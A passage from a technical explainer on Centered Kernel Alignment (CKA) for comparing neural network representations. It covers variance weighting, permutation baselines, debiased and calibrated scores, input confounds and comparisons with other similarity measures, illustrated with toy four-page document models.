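
CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (aᵢ·bⱼ)² / (√(Σᵢ λᵢ²) √(Σⱼ μⱼ²)).

Each list has a mean of zero and a length of 1, so aᵢ·bⱼ is the ordinary correlation between the two components across the images. CKA is therefore a sum of squared correlations between every component of one model and every component of the other, each weighted by the product of the two components' variances.

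In both model A and model B, page type has a variance of 16 on this scale and the other property has a variance of 4. The models' agreement about page type contributes 16 × 16 = 256 to the numerator. Perfect agreement about the other property would contribute only 4 × 4 = 16, so a direction with four times the variance counts sixteen times as much.

If both models multiply u1 by s, their CKA is s⁴/(s⁴ + 1). The models share exactly one property whatever the value of s, but their CKA is 0.06 at s = ½ and 0.99 at s = 3.

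Real representations have many directions, but a single large one can still dominate CKA. Suppose that one component carries half of the variance in each of two models and that 50 others carry 1 per cent each. If the models share only the large component, half of the variance in each model has no counterpart in the other, yet CKA is 0.25/0.255, or 0.98. As the first component's share of the variance nears 100 per cent in both models, CKA approaches the squared correlation between the two first components, whatever the others contain.

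The same weighting can give similar representations a low score. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives that if two representations are identical except for strong noise in one of them, spread over very many directions, the score falls to the order of √(k/P) or less. Here k is the number of dimensions in the noiseless representation and P is the number of inputs. With 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, √(k/P) is roughly 0.1. A low CKA score may therefore reflect high-variance directions that the rest of the network doesn't use.

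### High scores without the task variables

In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) tested how much two data sets must have in common to get a high similarity score. They used electrode recordings from five experiments on monkeys as targets. For each target, they started with random noise and adjusted it step by step to make it more similar to the recordings, as scored by CKA or another measure. During this process, they trained simple classifiers on the artificial data to test whether it contained the task information that the monkeys' neurons encoded.

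In one experiment, monkeys watched moving coloured dots and had to respond to either the colour or the motion, depending on a cue. A classifier could decode from the recorded neurons which of the two was relevant. When Cloos and colleagues optimised artificial data for CKA with these recordings, the score came close to 1, but the classifier still did worse on the artificial data than on the neurons. They got a different result with another data set, and found no threshold for a good score that held across measures and recordings.

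The order in which the artificial data acquired the target's components explains the gap. The largest component came first, and optimising for CKA captured the smaller ones only at very high scores. Optimising for angular Procrustes, a measure based on the best rotation from one representation to the other, captured them much earlier. Cloos and colleagues closely predicted these curves by replacing the recordings with random numbers that had the same variance in each component, so most of the effect comes from how variance is distributed across the components rather than from anything specific to neurons.

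They also derived what happens to the score when noise of equal variance replaces a single component k. Compared with the original data, the altered data have a CKA of approximately

Σ_{i≠k} λᵢ² / Σᵢ λᵢ².

The four pages are a small example of this. Model B is model A with the stamp replaced by an unrelated contrast of the same size, and the formula again gives 256/272, or about 0.94. A measure that depended on the variances instead of their squares would give 16/20, or 0.80. The scores computed on the five sets of recordings matched the prediction.

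These artificial data sets were made only to raise a score, and developers don't train VLMs for that purpose. The result shows that CKA can be near 1 even when task information is missing, but not how often this happens between trained networks. Cloos and colleagues also point out that the curves depend on the optimisation method as well as the measure.

### Low scores without a change in function

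Whereas Cloos and colleagues looked at high scores, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, mostly studied how to lower CKA without affecting what a network does. Their main theorem concerns two copies of the same representations. In one copy, they shift a subset S of the inputs by the same distance in the same direction. As the distance grows, the CKA of the two copies approaches

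ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖m‖²/q × √D.

Here ρ is the share of inputs in S, m is their mean before the shift, and q is the average squared length of all the centred vectors. D is the effective dimension, the number of directions that carry most of the variance, computed as the participation ratio (Σᵢ λᵢ)²/Σᵢ λᵢ².

Suppose 300 pages have an effective dimension of 20, and one page that starts at a typical distance from the average is moved. As the shift grows, CKA between the original and the altered copy approaches 1/299 × √20, or about 0.015, even though the other 299 pages keep their positions relative to each other. This follows from the decomposition, because after a large enough shift the biggest component of the altered copy only separates the moved page from the rest, and CKA compares the original with that one contrast. Such a shift needn't affect the output, because it has no effect on the next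 layer if that layer's weights are at right angles to the direction of the shift.

One experiment used a small convolutional network that sorts photographs into ten classes. Part of the network's final hidden representations of 10,000 training images was shifted in a direction that didn't cross the boundaries between classes. As the shift grew, CKA between the original and shifted representations fell quickly to 0, although a single linear classifier still sorted both versions with more than 90 per cent accuracy. Moving the representation of just one image also lowered CKA drastically, but only over a much longer distance.

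In another experiment they retrained the network to produce a chosen CKA map between its layers while keeping its outputs the same. The original network's accuracy was 85.9 per cent. It was 85.5 per cent after retraining to make CKA between all layers as high as possible, and 85.4 per cent after retraining to make it as low as possible. They also produced maps in the shape of a Christmas tree and a carrot with almost no loss of accuracy. In the high-similarity version, retraining had moved the representations of a group of images from one class away from all the others, although the training target did not specify this change. CKA with an RBF kernel could be manipulated in much the same way.

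Davari and colleagues found high CKA scores between unlike networks without any manipulation. They compared a network trained normally with one trained on random labels and with an untrained one. CKA was high in the early layers, but the filters in these layers looked entirely different, and classifiers trained on them showed that they weren't equally useful.

Davari and colleagues don't conclude that researchers should give up linear CKA, and they concede that some of the problematic shifts may never occur in many applications. Their warning is strongest for models whose training the researcher doesn't know or control, such as published pre-trained models. Most comparisons of VLMs use such models.

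Large shifts of a few images do occur in ordinary training. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, studied very deep or wide image classifiers in which long runs of consecutive layers have a CKA near 1 with each other. A small group of images produced this pattern, and their positions along the first component were sometimes orders of magnitude further out than the median image's. These images had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in another of the same design with different random starting values.

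When the researchers left out the 10 per cent of images furthest along the first component, the pattern disappeared in all three training runs. In one run, leaving out 1 per cent was enough. RBF and cosine kernels were also sensitive to the dominant images, but less so than the linear kernel. A set of scanned pages could easily contain a similar group, such as nearly blank pages or scans with black borders. Two document models might then get a high CKA score because both separate the blank pages from the rest, or a low score because only one does.

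### Is the weighting a fault?

CKA's defenders can reply that weighting by variance is deliberate. Low-variance components may be noise or quirks of a single training run, and weighting them equally with the others would obscure the structure that networks share. Two of the CCA variants that Kornblith and colleagues tested drop or downweight these components for the same reason.

Kornblith and colleagues also looked at which components two separately trained networks shared. These were mostly the largest ones, and in the last layer before the output the networks shared about ten, the number of classes in the data. This fits the view that the large components hold what the task requires. However, the task had only ten possible answers, and reading a page has vastly more.

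Harvey and Lipshutz (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, show that CKA can be interpreted without geometry, as the average agreement between the best linear readouts from two representations over a distribution of things one might want to read out. This average can be high even when the readouts for one particular question disagree completely. In the four-page example, readouts for the type of page agree perfectly, but no readout from model B can recover the stamp.

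Whether this weighting is harmless depends on which components hold the information of interest. When a researcher averages a page's tokens into one vector, the largest components probably reflect layout, the amount of ink or the kind of document. Changing the last digit of an invoice number from 3 to 8 affects only a few of more than a thousand tokens, so such differences can hardly account for much of the variance, yet OCR models are built to get them right. Linear CKA is therefore a reasonable measure of whether two models group pages in a similar way, but a poor measure of whether they read characters in the same way.

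The score also doesn't show how either model arrives at its representation. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) points out that CKA and related measures were never meant to show that two systems use the same mechanism.

### Reporting the spectrum and removing the top components

The easiest safeguard is to publish the variance spectrum (the share of variance in each component) next to every CKA score. A reader can then work out what the score would be if the two models had only their largest component in common. For each model, the reader multiplies the largest component's share by the square root of the effective dimension, then multiplies the two results together. If both models have one component of 50 per cent and 50 of 1 per cent, the effective dimension of each is 3.9 and the score would be 0.98. An observed score of 0.98 would then provide no evidence of agreement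 beyond one direction.

The next step is to remove the top components and compute CKA again. Nguyen and colleagues did this in a 2020 paper for the long runs of similar layers, which they later traced to particular images. They plotted the share of each layer's variance explained by its first component, and the squared correlation between the first components of every pair of layers. They also plotted CKA with and without those components. The first component explained most of the variance in exactly the layers that were similar to each other, and removing it eliminated almost all of that similarity.

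It matters how the researcher removes a component. Deleting each model's own largest component can take different information out of each. The alternative is to choose one contrast between the images, such as model A's largest component, and subtract from every column of both matrices the part that follows it. The toy models show the difference:

| Models compared | CKA | Without each model's own largest component | Without the type of page in either model |
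|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.94 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 0.47 | 0 | 1 |

Models A and C encode the same two features, the stamp and the type of page, but weight them differently. Deleting each model's largest component leaves the stamp in A and the type of page in C, which have nothing in common. Removing the type of page from both models leaves the stamp in both, and the CKA score rises to 1. By running both tests, a researcher can distinguish models that encode different features from models that weight the same features differently.

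No rule fixes how many components to remove, so plotting CKA after removing one, two, five, ten and more is more informative than reporting a single value. The remainder has many small directions, which can produce a sizeable score by chance with only a few hundred pages, so each point needs its own baseline. A fall to near zero doesn't prove that the models differ in anything important, because the remainder may be mostly noise. Training a probe on the remainder, for instance to predict a word on the page, would show whether it still contains information the task needs.

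Looking at the images at both ends of each of the first few components can also show what produces the high score, for example if they are all blank pages or all receipts. Leaving out the most extreme 1 per cent of images and then the most extreme 10 per cent, as Nguyen and colleagues did, shows whether a few pages are responsible for it.

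## Baselines for chance, layer search and shared inputs

The CKA score expected by chance is not fixed. Two models with nothing in common might score 0.01 on one set of pages and 0.77 on another, depending on the number of pages and how evenly each model spreads them over the directions in its representation space. To find the chance level, researchers break the link between the models by shuffling which page in one is paired with which page in the other, then compute the score again. The scores from many such shuffles form the permutation baseline.

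### Why unrelated models score above zero

The squared correlations that make up CKA can't be negative, so chance correlations add up instead of cancelling out.

The average score under shuffling follows from the decomposition into components aᵢ and bⱼ, which are centred lists of length 1. A centred list of n numbers can point in n − 1 independent directions, and a random shuffle favours none of them, so (aᵢ·bⱼ)² averages 1/(n − 1). Putting this into the decomposition gives

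mean CKA = Σᵢ λᵢ Σⱼ μⱼ / ((n − 1) √(Σᵢ λᵢ²) √(Σⱼ μⱼ²)) = √(D_X D_Y) / (n − 1).

D_X and D_Y are the effective dimensions of the two models, measured by the participation ratio. The baseline is therefore their geometric mean divided by n − 1. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that the formula is exact for any two representations, and notes that statisticians already knew it for the RV coefficient, an older statistic identical to linear CKA.

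The four pages of the earlier example show how high this baseline can be. Models A and B each have variances of 16 and 4, so their effective dimension is 20²/272, or 1.47, and the baseline is 1.47/3, or 0.49. The 24 possible shuffles of model B fall into six equally common groups:

| B's larger column now follows | B's smaller column now follows | Standard CKA | Debiased CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Stamp | 1 | 1 |
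| Type | Colour | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Stamp | Type | 0.47 | −0.04 |
| Stamp | Colour | 0.24 | −0.50 |
| Colour | Type | 0.24 | −0.50 |
| Colour | Stamp | 0.06 | −0.85 |

The second row shows the true pairing. A third of all shuffles score at least as high, so a CKA of 0.94 on four pages is not evidence that the two models represent those pages similarly.

With more pages, the baseline depends heavily on how the variance is distributed. Suppose two models produce independent noise with equal variance in each of 1,024 features. Given unlimited images, each would have an effective dimension of 1,024. But 300 images can vary along at most 299 directions, and sampling gives some of these more variance than others, which reduces the effective dimension to about 231. The baseline is then 231/299, or 0.77. If one or two directions dominate the variance in both models, the baseline for 300 images is between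 0.003 and 0.007.

Dominant directions are therefore most likely to be a problem for the models whose scores are least affected by chance. A shuffled baseline can't reveal this problem when a high score rests on one large component, because the models really do share that component.

### Debiased CKA

Nearly all of the baseline comes from the diagonals of the Gram matrices, which contribute 299/300 of the mean shuffled numerator when there are 300 images. Each diagonal entry is the dot product of an image's feature vector with itself, so it's positive in every model, and shuffling the images always pairs diagonal entries with other diagonal entries.

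Debiased CKA leaves them out. Let K° and L° be the two Gram matrices with their diagonals set to zero, and let **1** be a column of n ones, so that **1**ᵀK°**1** is the sum of all entries of K°. The unbiased estimator of HSIC is

HSICᵤ(K, L) = [tr(K°L°) + (**1**ᵀK°**1**)(**1**ᵀL°**1**)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 **1**ᵀK°L°**1**/(n − 2)] / (n(n − 3)).

The second and third terms perform the centring. Debiased CKA is HSICᵤ(K, L) divided by the square root of HSICᵤ(K, K) × HSICᵤ(L, L). Its mean under shuffling is exactly zero, so about half of all unrelated pairs should get a slightly negative score.

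Shi and colleagues also give the standard deviation of the debiased score under shuffling, which is √(2/(n(n − 3))) for n pages and any two models. For four pages this is 0.71, so a score of 0.88 is not evidence of similarity. For 300 pages it's 0.005, so a score of 0.02 would be four standard deviations above chance but still negligible as a similarity.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, tested standard and debiased CKA, first on pure noise. They compared a 1,024 × 1,024 random matrix with others that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. Standard CKA rose with the number of columns, from roughly 0.07 to 0.71 according to an approximation they quote for random matrices, while debiased CKA stayed at zero.

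They then compared the layers of two image classifiers with brain recordings from people looking at photographs. The recordings used functional MRI for 720 images and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields outside the head, for 1,854. Each comparison was run once with the recordings matched to the correct images and once with the recordings shuffled. With MRI data from the primary visual cortex, standard CKA was only slightly higher for matched recordings than for shuffled ones. With MEG there was no difference. Debiased CKA was zero for all shuffled data, slightly positive for matched MRI data, and zero for matched MEG data. It also recovered an established pattern that did not appear with standard CKA, in which early visual areas resemble early network layers and later areas resemble later layers.

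Murphy and colleagues noticed that shuffled recordings scored differently from random numbers, and suggested that standard CKA responds partly to a general structure typical of brain data. The formula for the baseline offers a simpler explanation. Neighbouring points in the brain respond alike, so the recordings have fewer effective dimensions than noise of the same size, and shuffling doesn't change this. Murphy and colleagues also tried noise with the same mean and standard deviation as each recorded point, and got the same scores as with ordinary noise. This fits the explanation, because the points in this noise were still independent of one another.

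Debiasing corrects for a limited number of images. A study may also have a limited number of features, as when electrodes reach only a few hundred of the cells in a brain area. Chun and colleagues proposed an estimator for sparsely sampled inputs and features in 2025. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, tested a version of it that corrects for dependence between features, using artificial data with independent features. When the representations shared a signal, its score stayed near the maximum at every width, far above debiased CKA, but it fluctuated widely around zero when they shared nothing. Because the data lacked the dependence this version is meant to correct, the results are weak evidence of how it would perform on brain recordings. Missing features are rarely a problem for VLMs, because researchers can record every feature of a layer.

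### Calibrated scores

Debiasing works only for CKA. Gröger and colleagues, the EPFL group mentioned earlier, developed a correction for any similarity measure with a known maximum. It takes four steps:

1. Compute the score s for the correct pairing.
2. Shuffle the images of one model K times, and compute the score each time. They recommend at least 200 shuffles.
3. Sort all K + 1 scores, and take the one at the 95 per cent position as the threshold τ. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201.
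4. Report max((s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0) as the calibrated score.

A calibrated score of 0 now marks the upper end of the range that chance produces, and identical representations still score 1. If s is 0.85 and τ is 0.78, the calibrated score is 0.32. If τ is 0.02 instead, it's 0.85.

They also report a p-value, which they calculate by adding one to the number of shuffled scores at or above s, then dividing by K + 1. The p-value measures the evidence that the models have anything in common, whereas the calibrated score measures how much. On 10,000 images, a tiny similarity could easily have a very small p-value.

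The division by 1 − τ matters because chance also inflates the scores of models that do share something. Gröger and colleagues prove this for two noisy copies of the same signal. The CKA of the copies is below 1 with unlimited images, but with a fixed number of images it approaches 1 as the vectors get longer. This happens because long random vectors are nearly at right angles to each other, so both Gram matrices come to resemble the identity matrix. If the CKA with unlimited images is 0.25, then with 1,024 features and 300 images the expected score is about 0.83 and the baseline 0.77. Rescaling gives (0.83 − 0.77)/(1 − 0.77), which is 0.25 before rounding. Real representations are less regular, so the rescaling won't be as exact.

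### Searching for the best pair of layers

Reporting the highest score in a map of layer pairs adds to the inflation. Gröger and colleagues show that the expected maximum over M pairs of unrelated layers can exceed the average by an amount that grows no faster than √(log M). They also simulated models with 2 to 128 layers of pure noise, and the highest CKA rose with the number of layers.

The proposed remedy is to shuffle the images of one model, using the same order for all its layers, then recompute the whole CKA map and record its maximum. The maxima from a few hundred repetitions set the threshold for the observed maximum. Calibrating each cell separately and then taking the highest isn't enough, as the simulation confirmed, because it doesn't account for the search across layer pairs.

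Shuffling adds little computing time because each shuffle only reorders a Gram matrix that has already been computed. On a graphics card from 2017, 200 shuffles added 20 milliseconds per pair of layers for linear CKA. At that rate, they would add about ten seconds to the map of 504 scores for a 28-layer and an 18-layer model.

### The reanalysis of 204 vision-language pairs

Gröger and colleagues used this method to re-examine the main evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which links convergence to capability. They ran 1,024 Wikipedia images through 17 vision models and the images' captions through 12 language models, then scored each of the 204 model pairs by its best-matching layers. The vectors had up to eight times as many dimensions as there were images, a ratio at which pure noise would score about 0.89.

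For each measure, they then correlated the scores with the language models' ranking by capability:

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with an RBF kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (48 pairs only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, 10 neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Neighbour overlap is the share of each input's nearest neighbours that two models have in common. Its chance baseline for k neighbours among n inputs is k/(n − 1), about 0.01 here. This is the same for every model, so calibration hardly changes the trend. The researchers found the same contrast when they compared video models with language models. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the overall geometry.

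All 204 pairs still scored above chance at the 5 per cent level on both kinds of measure, most of them with the lowest p-value that 500 shuffles allow. The evidence that more capable language models are more similar to vision models weakened, but some of it remains for linear CKA, where the correlation is 0.45, although the paper's wording suggests a flat line.

With a very narrow RBF kernel, their raw scores were close to 1, but for most pairs they were indistinguishable from shuffled scores. Such a kernel treats every image as similar only to itself, so each Gram matrix is nearly the identity. A centred identity matrix has an effective dimension of n − 1, which makes the baseline exactly 1. Reporting RBF scores alongside linear ones, which is sensible for Transformers, therefore requires a separate baseline for each bandwidth.

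### Effective dimension and the choice of protocol

Gröger and colleagues attribute the inflation to width (the length of the vectors). In pure noise, width and effective dimension rise together, so their simulations can't separate the two. In trained models, the two can differ a great deal. Two layers with 3,584 features each could have effective dimensions of 2 and 200, which would give baselines of 0.007 and 0.67 on 300 images. Wider models tend to have higher baselines. In two families of vision models, the threshold correlated with total width at 0.88. But according to the formula, width raises the baseline only by raising the effective dimension.

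Shi and colleagues build on this to argue that calibration can itself create or destroy a trend. The highest raw score in a map may come from one pair of layers, while the threshold is set mainly by whichever pair has the highest baseline. Take a small and a large language model, each compared with the same vision model:

| | Highest raw score | Highest baseline in the map | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
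| Small model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Large model | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The large model has a higher raw score than the small one but a lower calibrated score. Its raw score of 0.35 might come from layers with a baseline of only 0.05, in which case the ranking reverses because of other layers that did not produce that score.

They checked whether this happens in four families of language models, using the same 1,024 captioned images and 17 vision models. For each family, they computed the rank correlation between a model's size and its best CKA with each vision model, averaged over the 17.

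| Family | Raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In all four families, the threshold followed the highest baseline. The trend collapsed or reversed where that baseline grew at least as fast as the raw score, and persisted in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster. When the researchers fixed the layers in advance, at the middle or end of each model, the calibrated CKA trend kept its sign in every family. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

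This is a good objection to the claim that global convergence disappears, but it doesn't establish convergence. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, so no trend in those families could reach significance. Two of the team's forecasts also failed. They had predicted that calibration would weaken the trend in Pythia, and that calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum would preserve the trend in LLaMA-1, but the LLaMA-1 trend was −0.88. The fixed-depth trends also depend on how the activations are prepared. With the original study's procedure, which clips extreme values before scaling each vector to length 1, the trend for BLOOMZ at mid-depth was 0.70. Without the clipping it was −1.00. The trend in neighbour overlap changed by a similar amount, from 0.84 to −0.92.

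The two papers also report different results for debiased CKA. Its mean under shuffling is zero at every layer, and its standard deviation on 1,024 images is 0.0014, so calibration should barely change the scores. Consistent with this, Shi and colleagues found that their trends moved by 0.06 or less. Gröger and colleagues, however, report a fall from 0.65 to −0.01. They pooled models from several families and ranked them by capability instead of size, but it isn't obvious how that would produce such a large difference unless the debiased scores were tiny.

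When comparing a specialist with a general VLM, it is probably safest to choose the layers in advance and report debiased CKA. Debiased CKA also helps if a search over layers is unavoidable, because its scores under shuffling have the same mean and spread for every pair of layers. The maximum score still needs a separate threshold, computed from the maximum scores under shuffling.

### Similarity inherited from the images

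Shuffling tests whether the two models' representations of the same image are related. They nearly always are, because both models received that image. Even two untrained networks can produce related representations, simply because dark pages produce different activations from light ones in both networks.

Shared inputs alone can produce a high CKA. Suppose that 300 images vary equally along 10 independent directions, and that two untrained networks each compute 1,000 random weighted sums of them. These sums roughly preserve the dot products between images, so both networks' Gram matrices approximate that of the images themselves. CKA is about 0.99, compared with 0.03 after shuffling the image order for one network.

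Gröger and colleagues did a similar experiment and found calibrated scores of zero for unrelated random networks with the same inputs. They take this as evidence that calibration removes the effect of shared inputs, but the result holds only when the inputs vary in very many directions relative to the number of random features. Scanned pages differ mostly in layout and amount of ink, so they are unlikely to meet this condition. Davari and colleagues found high CKA between the early layers of trained and untrained networks.

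Stronger controls replace the shuffled model with a representation that depends on the images but involves no learning. In the simplest, the researcher shrinks each page to a small greyscale picture, treats its pixels as the representation and computes CKA between them and each model. If one model scores 0.9 against the pixels and the other 0.8, and the pixels are all the two models have in common, their score with each other should be about 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, because CKA is the cosine of the angle between two centred Gram matrices.

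The paper that introduced the control in this form, *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022), goes a step further. It found that the similarity matrices of different networks correlate strongly with that of the inputs, especially in shallow layers. The proposed correction uses regression to remove the input matrix from both models' matrices and then compares what is left. For centred Gram matrices, a regression on the input matrix alone gives the usual partial correlation:

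(s_AB − s_AP s_BP) / √((1 − s_AP²)(1 − s_BP²)).

Here s_AB is the CKA between the two models, and s_AP and s_BP are their CKA scores against the pixels. With pixel scores of 0.9 and 0.8, the correction reduces a CKA of 0.75 to 0.11 and a CKA of 0.90 to 0.69. On public image and text data, the corrected measures distinguished networks with similar learned content from random networks. They also detected small differences between models adapted to different domains that the uncorrected measures missed.

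Regressing out pixel similarity can remove too much or too little. It removes similarity due to layout, which is visible in the pixels but is also useful for a document model to represent. Pixel similarity is also a crude measure of how alike two pages are. Moving the text down by a few lines changes most of the pixels without changing the content, so the regression may miss simple properties that both models represent, such as the number of lines.

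Untrained copies of the two models can show how much of their similarity comes from architecture, patches and pooling alone. The researcher gives the copies random parameters and the same images, then computes CKA between them in the same way as for the originals. Both the vision encoder and the language model need random parameters, because a trained encoder would pass on what it had learned. Several random draws are better than one. The comparison should also use debiased CKA, since an untrained layer may have a very different effective dimension from a trained one.

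A third control keeps the trained models but shuffles pages only within each type, so invoices swap with invoices and letters with letters. The baseline then includes all the similarity that comes from the models telling the two types apart. In the four-page example, half of these restricted shuffles score 1 and the other half 0.94. The true score of 0.94 is therefore the lowest possible and reflects only the type of page. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles for a different reason, which is that ordinary shuffles aren't valid for images that come in groups. Pages from the same PDF form such a group because they share a typeface, a scanner and often a template.

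### Testing a difference between two scores

Suppose a document specialist has a debiased CKA of 0.91 with its base model and a medical specialist has 0.95 with the same base, on the same 300 pages. Shuffling can show that both scores are above zero, but not whether they differ from each other, because different scores can have the same tiny p-value. The researcher also can't test the difference by swapping the two specialists' vectors on randomly chosen pages, because the resulting matrix would mix two sets of coordinates.

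The bootstrap is the standard way to estimate how much the gap would vary with a different sample of pages. It repeatedly draws 300 pages at random from the original 300, allowing repeats, and recalculates the statistic each time. This works well for averages, but CKA compares pages with each other, so repeated pages distort it. On average, a bootstrap sample leaves out 37 per cent of the pages and includes some of the others more than once. The similarity between two copies of a page is the page's similarity with itself, which is large and positive in both models.

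Repeated pages in a bootstrap sample bring back the bias that debiased CKA removes. A sample of n pages contains on average n − 1 off-diagonal entries that compare a page with its own copy, and setting the diagonal to zero doesn't remove them. For the independent noise with 1,024 features and 300 images, debiased CKA should be zero, but it averages about 0.77 in bootstrap samples. Standard CKA rises from 0.77 to about 0.87. The distortion is far smaller when a few directions dominate, but it still differs between models with different effective dimensions, so it can create or hide a gap between their CKA scores.

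Sampling without repeats avoids the problem. The researcher draws 150 of the 300 pages at random, computes both scores and their difference, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. Half is a convenient size because, for a statistic that behaves roughly like an average over pages, the standard deviation across random halves approximates the standard error for the full set without rescaling. The researcher should use debiased CKA, because halving the number of pages nearly doubles the baseline of the standard version when a few directions dominate. If many pages come from the same documents, the researcher should sample whole documents instead of pages.

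Computing the difference within each half, instead of comparing separate error margins, is important because an unusual batch of pages tends to move both scores in the same direction. If each score has a standard error of 0.03 and the two have a correlation of 0.9 across halves, the standard error of their difference is only 0.013. The gap of 0.04 is then about three standard errors, although the separate margins overlap. Scores from different image sets, such as pages and photographs, can't be paired this way, so their squared standard errors add. With a standard error of 0.03 for each score, the same gap would be less than one standard error.

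All of this accounts only for the choice of images. Retraining on the same data in a different random order would produce a different specialist, and perhaps a different score. Developers usually publish a single checkpoint, so a clear gap between two specialists' scores may still come from random variation between training runs rather than the difference between documents and medical images.

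## Checking the result with other measures and with tests of function

A debiased CKA score well above chance shows that two models arrange a set of pages similarly, mostly along the largest principal components of their representations. Other similarity measures can reveal differences in the smaller components or in which pages are close neighbours. Testing whether one model could use the other's representations requires functional experiments on the models themselves.

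### Six measures on the same four pages

The four pages used to compute CKA by hand also show how the other measures differ. Models A and B both represent page type strongly but have no other property in common. Models A and C both represent page type and stamp, but A represents type more strongly and C represents stamp more strongly.

**Canonical correlation analysis (CCA)** finds the weighted sum of X's columns and the weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate most strongly with each other. It then finds further pairs in the same way, keeping each new sum uncorrelated with the earlier ones. A common summary is the mean squared correlation, (1/p) Σᵢ ρᵢ², where ρᵢ is the correlation of pair i and p is the smaller of the two column counts. The result depends on whether a property can be read out linearly, regardless of how strongly the model represents it.

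**SVCCA** discards each model's smallest principal components and applies CCA to the rest. This removes noise, but the result depends on the cut-off. If the researcher keeps 80 per cent of the variance, A and B retain only the type of page, and C retains only the stamp. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps every component but gives more weight to the pairs that account for more of one model's activations.

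**Procrustes distance** measures how far apart two representations remain after the best possible rotation or reflection R. With both matrices centred and scaled to a Frobenius norm of 1, and zeros added to the narrower one, it is

d² = min ‖X − YR‖² = 2 − 2‖XᵀY‖\*.

The last term is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values (for a diagonal matrix, the sizes of its entries). It equals 1 when the two representations differ only by a rotation, so it can serve as a similarity score. Like CKA, Procrustes ignores rotation and overall scale, but large components dominate it less. A shared component with four times the variance of another counts four times as much in Procrustes, compared with sixteen times in CKA.

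**Representational similarity analysis (RSA)**, a method from neuroscience, compares two models' tables of dissimilarities, often by rank correlation. With rank correlation, the result changes only if the order of the dissimilarities changes. For the four pages, we measure dissimilarity by ordinary distance.

**Neighbour overlap** is (1/n) Σᵢ |S_X(i) ∩ S_Y(i)| / k, where S_X(i) and S_Y(i) are the sets of image i's k nearest neighbours in the first and second models. It detects local differences, such as two similar invoices being neighbours in one model but not in the other, and does not measure how images beyond the k nearest are arranged.

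**Cross-validated linear prediction** fits a matrix W on some of the pages so that XW approximates Y, and then tests it on the others:

R² = 1 − ‖Y − XW‖² / ‖Y‖².

A regression needs to be tested on held-out pages, because with 300 pages and 3,584 features it can fit almost any target exactly. Four pages are too few to hold any out, so the table gives the fit to all four.

| Measure | A and B | A and C |
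|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| CCA | 0.50 | 1 |
| SVCCA, keeping 80% of the variance | 1 | 0 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| RSA | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Linear prediction | 0.80 | 1 |

CCA gives 1 for models A and C because they contain the same information. Neighbour overlap gives 0 because no page keeps its nearest neighbour: A places the two invoices next to each other, while C places the two stamped pages next to each other.

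Linear prediction is the only one of these measures whose result depends on which model is used to predict the other. A general model that represents type, stamp and colour would predict all of model A, but model A couldn't predict the colour. If a small OCR specialist does only part of what a general model does, the general model should predict the specialist better than the specialist predicts the general model. CKA can't show this difference because it gives the same number in both directions.

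All of these scores need calibrating against shuffled pages, just as standard CKA does.

### Testing the measures against behaviour

The toy models don't show which measure to trust. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, proposed that a good measure should respond to changes that alter a network's behaviour, and only to those. They began with two simple checks on BERT, an older language model.

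The first check compared pairs of 12-layer BERT models trained from different random starting values. Measured by PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from the other model's layer 7 than from any other layer in its own network. CKA did better, since it could distinguish the other model's layer 7 from layers 4 and 10 of the same model. Procrustes could separate layers only when they were four or five apart.

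CKA did worst on the second check. Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, smallest first, until each measure's distance from the original layer exceeded its usual distance between two separately trained models. PWCCA reached that threshold with about 55 per cent of the components gone, Procrustes with about 85 per cent and CKA with 97 per cent. A probe that classified film reviews as positive or negative was 80 per cent accurate on the original layer, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Its accuracy had fallen to 75 per cent at PWCCA's threshold, 70 per cent at Procrustes's and 63 per cent at CKA's.

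Their main test turns this into a number. From a collection of models or layers, they took the one with the highest accuracy on some task as the reference. For each of the others, they computed its distance from the reference and the gap in accuracy, and then the rank correlation between distances and gaps:

| What varied | Accuracy measured on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run and layer | Probe for film reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
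| Training run and deleted components | Probe for film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning run | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning run | Sentences with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning run | Sentences with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

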